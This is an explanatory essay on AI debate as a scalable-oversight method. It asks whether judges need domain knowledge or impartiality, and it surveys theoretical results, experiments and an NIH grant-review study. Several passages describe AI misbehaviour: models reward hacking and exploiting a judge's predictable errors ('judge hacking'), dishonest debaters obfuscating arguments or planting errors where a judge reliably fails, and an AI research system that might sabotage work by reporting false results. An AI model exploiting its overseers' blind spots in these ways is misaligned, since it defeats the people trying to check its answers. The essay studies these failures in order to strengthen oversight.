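# Do judges of AI debates need domain knowledge, or should they be impartial and uninformed?

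## What does the judge do in an AI debate, and what might the judge know?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It is a form of scalable oversight, the term researchers use for methods that let people or weaker AI systems supervise more capable ones. The hope is that a judge who could not find the answer alone can still tell which argument holds up against the other side's objections.

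The proposal depends heavily on the judge but leaves open who the judge should be. A specialist can catch false statements about the subject, but may arrive with a mistaken opinion and keep it. A newcomer avoids that problem by having no opinion to defend, but may be unable to tell a sound argument from a plausible one. Courts face a similar problem, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post about the paper, compares the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

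### The procedure

Both systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so each system does best by raising its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest giving the judge instructions in ordinary language, such as to pick the system that "said the most useful true thing".

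In the original proposal, the two systems may give the same answer, since neither has to defend a false one. Experimenters, however, usually assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, to test whether the honest side wins.

The paper's running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when the debater whose turn it is can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind. If the judge had stopped listening after Alice's point about the passport, they would have wrongly picked Alaska, perhaps with some confidence. The judge never hears about most of the relevant considerations, such as the beaches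 or the weather in February. The debaters follow a single line of argument until it reaches a question narrow enough for the judge to decide, and by then the judge only needs to know whether two weeks is soon enough.

AI debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. The claim depends on the judge as much as on the debaters, because a refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one. The paper's formal results use an algorithm as the judge, so they cannot settle whether people can recognise a refutation.

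The judge's verdict decides the question at hand, as a jury's does. Developers also use verdicts from many debates to train the systems, by rewarding the winner of each one. Irving and colleagues care mainly about this training. They write that once it is over, users can take a system's opening answer and skip the debate, because a system trained against a capable opponent should open with an answer it can defend.

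In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a judge's verdicts as rewards to train a Google model on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker Google model. The model in training played both sides, writing a solution in one role and attacking it in the other. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solution, its author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a comparison run without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer. That result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors, instead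 of by being right, is known as judge hacking.

Training therefore changes what makes a good judge. Suppose one judge errs at random on a tenth of all questions, and another always errs on the same tenth. They are equally reliable on a question drawn at random, but the second is a worse source of reward because a debater can learn to exploit predictable errors but not random ones. The direction of the error matters too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a judge who accepts a wrong answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas a judge who rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. Irving and colleagues also expect human time to run short, so they propose training a model to imitate the human judges and decide most debates in their place. A gap in one person's knowledge could then affect verdicts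 on debates that no person reads.

### Consultancy and the direct-answer baseline

A judge who picks the right side after a debate may have already known the answer. Researchers therefore measure a direct-answer baseline, which is the judge's accuracy without a debater or adviser. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) measured this baseline by giving judge models only a question and two possible answers. For questions about an article, they also tested judges that could read the article, which shows how accurate the judges are with all the evidence.

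In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate, as a baseline, and again afterwards. This shows who changed their mind and in which direction, which an average over a separate group of judges would not show.

The other standard comparison is consultancy, in which one AI system argues for either the right answer or the wrong one, assigned at random, and the judge questions it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, with both human experts and an AI model as consultants. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge reads the same amount in both formats. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the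 common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true from false, that method teaches a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, and the direct-answer baseline is a harder test of whether debate adds anything. Consultants are assigned the correct answer half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant will be right half the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this is probably part of why debate beats consultancy. They added an open version of consultancy, in which the AI system chooses the answer it will defend.

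The judge who improves most from hearing debates may not be the most accurate judge afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specialist answers 80% of a set of questions correctly alone and 85% after hearing debates, while a newcomer goes from 50% to 75%. The newcomer improves much more, but the specialist is still more accurate, so readers need to know each judge's accuracy after debate, not just the gain, to choose between them.

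### Four things a judge can know

The word "knowledge" covers at least four things here, and a judge may have any of them without the rest.

The facts of the case are the details that determine the answer, such as what a trial recorded or what happens in a story. Domain knowledge is the background in a subject that a person brings to every case in the field. A prior belief is the answer a judge favours before the debate, and how strongly they favour it. It can come from expertise or from rumour, and researchers can study it separately from domain knowledge. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 partly because they could find judges with strong and differing beliefs about them.

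A judge may also be skilled at weighing arguments, such as noticing that a reply has dodged the objection or that a quotation does not support the claim attached to it. Irving and Askell (2019) write in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that this ability "is not the same as knowledge". They say expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, while the ability to evaluate an argument might. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), an analysis of people checking a single AI system's claims, similarly uses separate error rates for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

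An invented dispute shows how these can occur separately. A regulator wants to know whether a new blood-pressure drug damages the liver. One debater says it does and cites raised liver enzymes in the trial's patients. The other says it doesn't and blames a painkiller that many of the patients were also taking. Three people are available to judge, and none has seen the trial records.

The pharmacologist knows which painkillers strain the liver and how large a rise in enzymes should cause alarm, but has no view about this drug. The neutral layperson lacks that knowledge and also has no view. The convinced layperson lacks it too, but is sure the drug is dangerous because a relative fell ill while taking it. An impartial judge has no stake in the answer and does not lean towards either side, so the pharmacologist and the neutral layperson are both impartial. An uninformed judge lacks the facts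 or the background needed to answer the question alone. All three are uninformed about the trial, but only the two laypeople also lack the background. Replacing the pharmacologist with someone who knows less therefore does not guarantee impartiality, since the replacement might be the convinced layperson. Training does not guarantee it either, because a pharmacologist could be receiving fees from the manufacturer.

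Probability theory gives prior belief and domain knowledge different places in the calculation. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence would be if one answer were true than if the other were. Suppose the evidence about the painkiller, properly read, favours "safe" by nine to one. A judge who starts at even odds should end up 90% confident that the drug is safe. The convinced layperson, who starts out 90% confident that it is harmful, should end at 50% after reading the same evidence perfectly. Prior belief sets the starting odds, while domain knowledge helps a judge work out that the ratio is nine to one. The neutral layperson starts at the right odds but may give the painkiller story a ratio of nine or of one, depending on how well the debater tells it.

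In practice the two terms affect each other. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. A convinced layperson with this bias would give the evidence less than nine-to-one weight and would stay well above 50% on "harmful".

Expertise also tends to produce opinions. A pharmacologist who has followed similar drugs for years will usually lean one way, possibly for good reasons. The US Supreme Court faced the same problem with jurors in *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961, reproduced by FindLaw). It did not require jurors to be "totally ignorant of the facts and issues involved", noting that scarcely any of those best qualified to serve would have formed no impression of an important case. It was enough if a juror could lay that impression aside. This standard is looser than requiring no leaning, and probably more realistic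 for experts. Debate experiments can test whether judges meet it if they record what judges believed beforehand and check whether those who started out wrong changed their minds.

### Making a judge who knows less

Debate is useful only when the debaters know more than the judge. Otherwise, as Irving and Askell note, asking the judge directly is enough. Experimenters create this knowledge gap in two ways.

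Information asymmetry comes from giving the debaters material that the judge cannot see. Michael and colleagues hid science-fiction stories from their judges, who could hardly have guessed the answers in advance. In 91% of the debates, the judges began with a probability between 45% and 55%. Such a design withholds the facts of the case, so domain knowledge and prior belief have almost no effect on the judge's decision.

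In a debate with capability asymmetry, the debaters reason better or know more than the judge, but everyone sees the same material. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the debating model could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract puzzles and the judging model only 12.5%, though both saw the whole puzzle. Carro and colleagues had an AI model argue about little-known scientific developments before people with no expertise in them. Of the two kinds of gap, capability asymmetry is closer to the one between a pharmacologist and a layperson, and to what people would face when supervising a system that outthinks them.

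In the first debate experiment, the judge had less information than the debaters. No AI system in 2018 could argue well in natural language, so Irving and colleagues used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of each digit. They trained it beforehand on randomly chosen pixels containing ink. On its own, a judge that saw six pixels named the correct digit 59.4% of the time, and one that saw four did so 48.2% of the time.

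Two programs that could see the whole image then debated. One declared the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing inked pixels until the judge had its six or four. The judge gave the win to whichever digit scored higher. The honest side won 88.9% of the games with six pixels and 85.2% with four. OpenAI's intuitive explanation is that an image is likely to contain more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie.

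These figures somewhat overstate how much debate helps. The judge chose among ten digits when working alone but only two in the debate, although the liar's winning if any of the nine possible lies worked partly offset this. Irving and colleagues also ran a harder version, which gives a fairer comparison. Nobody declared a digit, the judge chose among all ten, and any mistake counted as a win for the liar. The gain was smaller, with the honest side winning 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four, compared with 59.4% and 48.2% for the judge alone.

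In the declared version, most of the lies that worked passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. These lies were easy, probably because debaters could reveal only ink, so the honest side could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The liar could find and exploit this weakness, a small early case of judge hacking, because the programs had full access to the judge and searched for the moves most likely to sway it.

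The judge in this experiment had learned from its training what digits look like, but it had not seen the image. The result supports debate before a judge who has background knowledge but not the evidence. It gives no reason to think that a judge who had never seen a digit would do as well.

### Bias and missing knowledge as separate limits

Irving and Askell's reasons why people give wrong answers include cognitive and ethical biases, such as snap judgement and favouring one's own group, and lack of domain knowledge. In their example, deciding whether an injury counts as malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Some questions might have no fully informed judge, because they call for more specialties than any one person has or, with sufficiently advanced AI, deeper expertise than any human has.

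They think debate could help with either limit. A biased judge who is willing to adjust could do so once a debater exposes the bias. A judge who can check facts but does not know where to look could follow an honest debater's directions. But debate could also make bias worse, because a judge who enjoys hearing a prejudice confirmed would reward the debater who confirms it, and training would then produce more arguments that do so.

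A lack of knowledge can mislead even an impartial judge. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in which two experts argued over a question in theoretical computer science before a layperson. The layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In a later debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a certain class of logic problem, a lay judge asked questions throughout, and everyone who judged the transcript identified the honest side. The judge's questions may not explain the better result, since the topic had also changed, and Irving and Askell warn against treating these transcripts as data.

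Irving and colleagues had already raised both worries in their 2018 paper. To illustrate the problem of missing knowledge, they imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might narrow the dispute to a single inference that the judge can check by its form, without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this suggestion to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical.

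Irving and Askell guess that debate corrects a judge's errors when the judge's ability is above some threshold, and makes them worse when it is below. They call this only an intuition, and they do not know which side of the threshold people fall on. They also do not assume that choosing experts would solve the problem. They write that there is evidence that domain expertise reduces bias, but that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

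## How little does the judge need to know in theory?

In theory, the judge can know very little. The debaters search through the considerations and leave the judge one small claim to check. A judge who can check that claim needs no view on the larger question. If this works, a newcomer can judge as well as a specialist, and has no professional opinions to defend.

In the holiday debate, the judge's last decision is whether two weeks is soon enough for a passport. Until then, as Irving and colleagues explain, the judge only needs to compare two destinations. If Alice opens with a poor choice, Bob wins by naming a better one, so Alice does best to open with the best destination there is, and the judge never has to think of it. Hidden flaws, such as the passport problem, come out because the other debater gains by raising them. A debater who switches answers loses. If Alice replied to "Bali"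 with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she would lose because Bali was enough to beat her first answer, Alaska.

Irving and colleagues describe the possible arguments about a question as a tree, with each debate as a single path through it. The right answer depends on the whole tree, which is too large to show anyone. But each debater picks the strongest available reply at every turn, so an unanswered objection is evidence that no good answer exists anywhere in the tree. Irving and colleagues compare judging a debate to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

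The comparison with Go also shows how heavily the argument depends on the debaters' skill. If the debaters are weak, an objection may go unanswered only because nobody thought of the answer.

### A limited judge with perfect debaters

Irving and colleagues make the argument precise with complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the question gets longer. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists roughly equate "feasible" with polynomial time.

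Working alone, such a judge can answer the problems in the class P, which are those that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. If an adviser supplies a solution, the judge can also handle the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check but may be hard to find, as with a very large sudoku. An opponent who attacks the solution extends the judge's reach again. Alice makes a statement x, Bob makes a reply y, and Alice wins on question q if:

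there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, Alice has a statement that convinces the judge no matter what Bob says. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

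One of the paper's examples is counting primes, and a small version shows how the debate narrows. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims there are 26. The judge asks her to split the total between the two halves of the range, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The second count is one too high, so Bob disputes it. Alice then splits her 11 between 50–74 and 75–99, and Bob again picks the half with the false count. They repeat this until the dispute has narrowed to 88–99, 88–93, 91–93, and finally the claim that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and gives Bob the win.

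Each step roughly halves the range, so a dispute about the primes below a billion would take about 30 steps. The judge adds up a few pairs of numbers and tests one number at the end. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to pursue.

This judge doesn't know how many primes a large range contains and couldn't feasibly count them. But the judge does know what a prime is, how to test for one, and that the counts for the two halves must add up to the count for the whole. Irving and colleagues proved that for each problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge for whom debate works, and a judge chosen this way has the rules of the subject built in. The theorem therefore supports using a judge who is uninformed about the answer, but not one who lacks domain knowledge.

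The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Human judgement as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses two unrealistic assumptions, that debaters are perfect and that an algorithm is a good model of a person reading a contract. It treats human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory means a black box that answers any question in a single step, so nobody has to describe how it works. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time, and the judge needs far less than either. "Doubly-efficient" refers to the limited computation needed by both the honest debater and the judge.

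Both the debaters and the judge can consult the oracle. An AI model answers the debaters' queries by predicting what a person would say, but a real person has to answer the judge's queries, so the aim is to keep those few.

In the simplest version, Alice writes out her entire chain of reasoning, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgements this takes stays constant however long the reasoning is. Their example is a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but having experts read every draft in full would be too expensive. With debate, a rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length.

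People also disagree with each other, so a second version treats each human answer as partly random. Alice now predicts how likely people are to agree with each step. In the paper's example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes one study and predicts a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

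The number of human judgements in this version grows with the square of K, which measures how far the final answer can shift when people's judgements shift slightly. K can be very large. With K at 1, the constants printed with the protocol imply roughly 20 million judgements on the disputed step (taking the logarithm in the formula as natural), so a "constant" number of judgements may still be too many to collect in practice. However, proofs like this one rarely aim for small constants, and the paper's computer-checked version uses different ones.

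These results limit how much judgement the procedure uses, but they don't establish who should provide it. A lawyer would be the natural person to ask about the disputed clause, and someone trained in research methods about the disputed study. Doubly-efficient debate could make a scarce expert's time go much further, but that doesn't make the expert unnecessary. The theory also defines the right answer as the one that follows from the oracle's replies, so it can't treat any of those replies as mistaken. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

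### How much the judge has to read

Debate reduces the amount a judge must read by even more. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) a judge must read, in the question and the debate combined, to be sure of deciding correctly.

They prove their main upper bound with the same method of pointing to an error. Suppose a computation consists of s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob names one gate where her value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, which needs log₂ s bits to identify one of s gates, and then three bits of Alice's work: the gate's two inputs and its output. For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits in total.

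It follows that the problems a judge can decide by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length are essentially those in PSPACE. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also gives the judge some advice that depends only on the question's length. So a judge needs to read very little to decide any problem that debate can settle efficiently.

According to the paper, a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem, but that figure is better read as a minimum. A judge needs at least about 20 queries whenever the answer depends on every bit of the question, but the number that suffices depends on the size of the computation. If checking the debate takes a trillion gates, the method above uses about 43 queries, which is still very few.

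Here too the judge has some background. All parties know how the gates connect, so the judge knows what each step should look like before reading it. The debaters are again all-powerful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

### When the debate is too short

The results so far assume that the debate lasts long enough to reach the decisive claim. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates that may end before then. In its model, a world is a list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. The debaters see the whole list and take turns revealing one feature each. They can't usefully lie about a feature, because the judge could check it and penalise them. The judge starts with correct probabilities for the features, updates them by Bayes' rule,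 and hears at most N revelations from each side. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

For example, a hypothetical bridge is safe only if all four of its cables are sound. Each cable independently has a 50% chance of being sound, so the judge initially believes there is a 1/16 chance, or about 6%, that the bridge is safe. In fact, all four cables are sound. One debater says the bridge is safe, and the other says it is unsafe.

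If each side has four turns, the honest debater reveals the cables one by one, and the judge's belief rises from 6% to 12.5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. The other debater can only mention irrelevant features, such as the colour of the paint, so the honest debater wins. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that honest answers win whenever each side has at least as many turns as there are relevant features.

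If each side has only two turns, the honest debater can reveal only two cables, which leaves the judge at a 25% probability that the bridge is safe. That is closer to "unsafe", so the dishonest debater wins. The judge reasons correctly and without bias, but the dishonest debater has the easier task, because showing that the bridge is safe takes four facts and the dishonest debater only has to avoid mentioning them.

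In the model, domain knowledge can also give a judge a more accurate starting estimate. Suppose that 95% of cables are sound, and that an engineer and a newcomer hear the same reports and update perfectly. The engineer knows the 95% figure and starts from it, but the newcomer starts by assuming the chances are even.

| Cables shown to be sound | Newcomer's belief that the bridge is safe | Engineer's belief |
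|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 81% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 86% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

In the two-turn debate, the newcomer now picks the wrong side and the engineer the right one. After four turns they agree completely. So background knowledge matters most when the debate stops early, and a full debate makes up for the lack of it. The same holds for a mistaken prior belief. A judge who wrongly thought that most cables were rotten would be even further from the truth than the newcomer after the second report, but would also reach 100% after the fourth. Kovařík and Carey leave judges with wrong priors to future work, but suggest that failures that are rare with an unbiased judge might become normal with a biased one.

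They describe two other ways for the honest debater to lose. A dishonest debater can stall by raising a problem that looks serious until someone explains it, such as a rust stain on the bridge. The honest debater must then use a turn to show that the rust is only on the surface. After two such distractions in a four-turn debate, the judge has heard about only two cables. A judge who already knew that surface rust was harmless would not need the explanation.

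On some questions, the judge also makes no partial progress. If the answer depends on whether the number of sound cables is odd or even, and each cable has a 50% chance of being sound, the judge is still at 50% after three reports. With other starting probabilities, the judge's belief can swing from one side to the other with every report, so that whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this by reversing the order of speakers. If the result changes much, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Experimenters can do this without knowing the right answer.

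The model leaves out part of what makes debate promising, because the debaters can only reveal basic facts. They can't make a broad claim and then defend it in smaller and smaller pieces, as Alice did with the primes. Kovařík and Carey think allowing such claims would make debates shorter and reward consistency.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Even a long debate about broad claims can fail if the honest debater doesn't know which piece to attack. Alice's false count of primes was easy to expose because Bob could work out which half was wrong. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater breaks a question into pieces so that an error lies somewhere among them, but neither debater has enough computation to find it, even if both know the argument is wrong. Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it arose without prompting in experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras think debaters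 may naturally drift towards such arguments in some settings (*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, 2025). *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which develops protocols with a single AI system instead of two debaters, also lists obfuscated arguments among the limitations that recent work on debate has examined.

Alice might support a false conclusion with an argument that has 100 steps, all of which must be true for it to work. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the usual rules Bob has to name a faulty step, so he guesses. In 99 cases out of 100 he picks a true step, the judge correctly upholds it, and Alice wins.

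More domain knowledge would help this judge only if it were enough to find the error that both debaters missed, and a judge who knew that much would hardly need the debaters. Impartiality doesn't help, because the judge's verdict on the step was right. The judge also can't distrust every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because a correct argument of 100 steps looks the same.

Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her full argument in steps a person could check. That gives up much of what narrowing was supposed to achieve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that, for a large piece of software, it would mean documenting how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

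Prover-estimator debate changes the debaters' jobs instead. Alice, the prover, still breaks the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins. In the 100-step example, Bob can rate every step at 99%. Alice doesn't know which step is false, so she can't identify a rating that is badly wrong. But if the steps are independent, those ratings give the conclusion only a 37% chance of being true, so her argument fails.

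This simplified version shows why the burden moves to Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, without using much more computation than she does. An honest Bob therefore wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even when she obfuscates.

Honest arguments can also fail under this protocol. Suppose all 100 steps are true, and a dishonest Bob again rates each at 99%. His error on any one step is too small for Alice to expose, yet the probability of the conclusion again falls to 37%. To be useful, the protocol therefore needs a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step must be true fails this condition, but a conclusion that rests on a majority of 100 independent pieces of evidence meets it, because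 lowering each piece from 100% to 99% barely changes the probability that most of them are true.

If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to establish a true answer, but a dishonest one still can't establish a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. However, if the debaters obtain stability by combining many pieces of evidence, safety depends on those pieces being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. Ten studies that all used the same faulty instrument would look like ten independent pieces of evidence. Someone has to know the subject well enough to notice this, but it doesn't have to be the judge who decides the final claim.

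### What the judge must still get right

All of these protocols end with a small claim that the judge must decide correctly, and even a small claim may need a specialist. In the 2025 paper's example, a dispute about a large change to a piece of software narrows to which version of a library the company's live system uses. A programmer with access to the system could settle that in a minute, but someone who had never worked with software might not know where to look or what a library was. Irving and colleagues concede in OpenAI's post that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts, either because they lack the ability or they believe what they want to believe.

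A judge's predictable mistakes are especially damaging because the debaters decide which small claims the judge sees. Suppose the judge in the prime debate thinks that 91 is prime, an easy mistake because it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. This judge is right about 99 of the 100 numbers, but if Alice knows about the mistake, she can hide her extra prime at 91 and win every time. So a judge's overall accuracy on small claims isn't enough to show how reliable the debates will be.

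*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats predictable errors differently from random ones. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the system through debate, with a model imitating human judges. The argument works only if those judgements reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that judges will face.

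Buhl and colleagues assume that random human errors "wash out" during training. They worry about systematic errors, such as those from bias or emotion, and require that people's judgements not depart too far from reality and that the model's imitation not depart too far from those judgements. Some systematic error is acceptable because their sketch covers only settings in which it would take many bad actions to cause serious harm.

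To show that human error is within the limit, they suggest running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers, and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. They also restrict the system to research questions that don't involve value judgements. They expect less bias on these questions, but still expect ordinary reasoning failures.

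Two of the problems they raise come from breaking a question into pieces at all. First, a dishonest debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only the final claim can't notice the change. Debates that let the judge compare a debater's answers on different claims would catch it, but prover-estimator debate does not. Second, some truths may not break down into steps, because people know them from long experience. Buhl and colleagues give the example of research taste, the sense of which projects are likely to work. An expert with that sense might reject a weak plan that an uninformed judge would accept after checking it one step at a time.

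They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case to secure. They suggest giving judges better tools, letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong, and finding the right number and type of judges.

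## Does expertise make human evaluators more accurate or more biased?

Expertise can make evaluators both more accurate and more biased, so whether an expert judges better than a newcomer depends on the size of each effect. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on unclear evidence, measures the two effects separately. Sensitivity (d) is how well a judge tells true cases from false ones, and bias (c) is how far the judge leans toward one answer regardless of the case.

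### How a better-informed judge can do worse

Suppose a judge hears debates about whether various drugs are safe, and half of them are. The model treats the judge's overall impression of each debate as a number, which is higher the safer the drug seems. These numbers follow a bell curve for each group of drugs, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d/2 for safe drugs and −d/2 for harmful ones, so the two groups overlap less when d is large. The judge answers "safe" whenever the number is above a cutoff, c. An unbiased judge sets the cutoff at zero, and a judge who is quick to suspect harm sets it higher.

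Let Φ(x) be the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below x. The judge recognises a safe drug with probability Φ(d/2 − c) and a harmful one with probability Φ(d/2 + c). Since half the drugs are safe, the judge's accuracy is the average of the two:

accuracy = ½[Φ(d/2 − c) + Φ(d/2 + c)]

| Judge | Safe drugs recognised | Harmful drugs recognised | Accuracy |
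|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased novice (d = 1, c = 0) | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Unbiased expert (d = 2, c = 0) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Biased expert (d = 2, c = 1) | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| More biased expert (d = 2, c = 1.5) | 31% | 99% | 65% |

The table is an illustration with invented values of d and c, not a finding about real judges. The expert with a bias of 1 still does better than the unbiased novice, while the expert with a bias of 1.5 does worse. An expert with a bias of about 1.27 would do as well as the novice.

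The comparison changes if an opponent can influence which cases the judge sees, as Alice did by hiding her extra prime at 91. If the opponent can always pick cases where the judge's bias favors the wrong answer, which here are safe drugs, accuracy is Φ(d/2 − c). The expert with a bias of 1 falls to 50% and the one with a bias of 1.5 falls to 31%, while the novice stays at 69%. An expert now needs a bias below 0.5 to beat the novice. Even if the opponent doesn't have complete control, the expert with a bias of 1 falls behind the novice once about 60% of the drugs are safe.

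A leaning can also make a judge more accurate. If 88% of the drugs in some class are harmful, a judge with d = 2 does best with a cutoff of 1, which makes them right 92% of the time, rather than 84% with a cutoff of zero. That leaning reflects useful knowledge about the class of drugs, but it would be a bias on an evenly split set. Experts could therefore look biased in an experiment partly because the experimenters chose an unusual mix of questions.

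A strong opinion reduces a judge's accuracy more when the judge knows less. In this model the best cutoff is the natural logarithm of the prior odds, divided by d, so a judge who learns less from each debate needs a stronger impression to overcome the same belief. A novice who is 88% sure that any given drug is harmful would set the cutoff at 2. On an evenly split set, this novice is right only 53% of the time, compared with 74% for an expert with the same belief. An uninformed judge beats a biased expert here only if the uninformed judge has no strong opinion.

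### Grant reviewers in their own field

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The NIH asks committees of working scientists to score applications. The reviewers who know most about an application often work in the same area, and may gain when that area attracts money and attention.

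To separate the two effects, Li needed to measure the quality of the applications, including those that the NIH rejected. Her 2013 draft of the paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, does this for almost 100,000 applications. Scientists who apply for these large grants have often nearly finished the research, and they commonly publish it even if they don't get the money. Li therefore matched the titles of applications to papers that the same applicants published too soon afterwards for a grant to have affected the work. She then used the citations to those papers to measure each application's quality.

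Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers probably cite good scientists more often, so a simple comparison could make quality look like favouritism. She therefore compared applicants who were reviewed at the same meeting and had been cited by the same number of committee members, but who differed in how many of those members were permanent rather than temporary. Permanent and temporary members had similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members had more influence.

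Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant biased the committee in the applicant's favor, raising the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. But the committee's decisions followed quality over 50% more closely when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. In the model's terms, closeness increased both sensitivity and bias.

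The benefits of reviewers' expertise slightly outweighed the costs of their bias. In the draft, Li estimates that treating applicants with close reviewers as if they had none would lower the quality of NIH-funded research by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published version, puts the figure at around 3%. In the published abstract, Li writes that the benefits only "weakly" dominate the costs.

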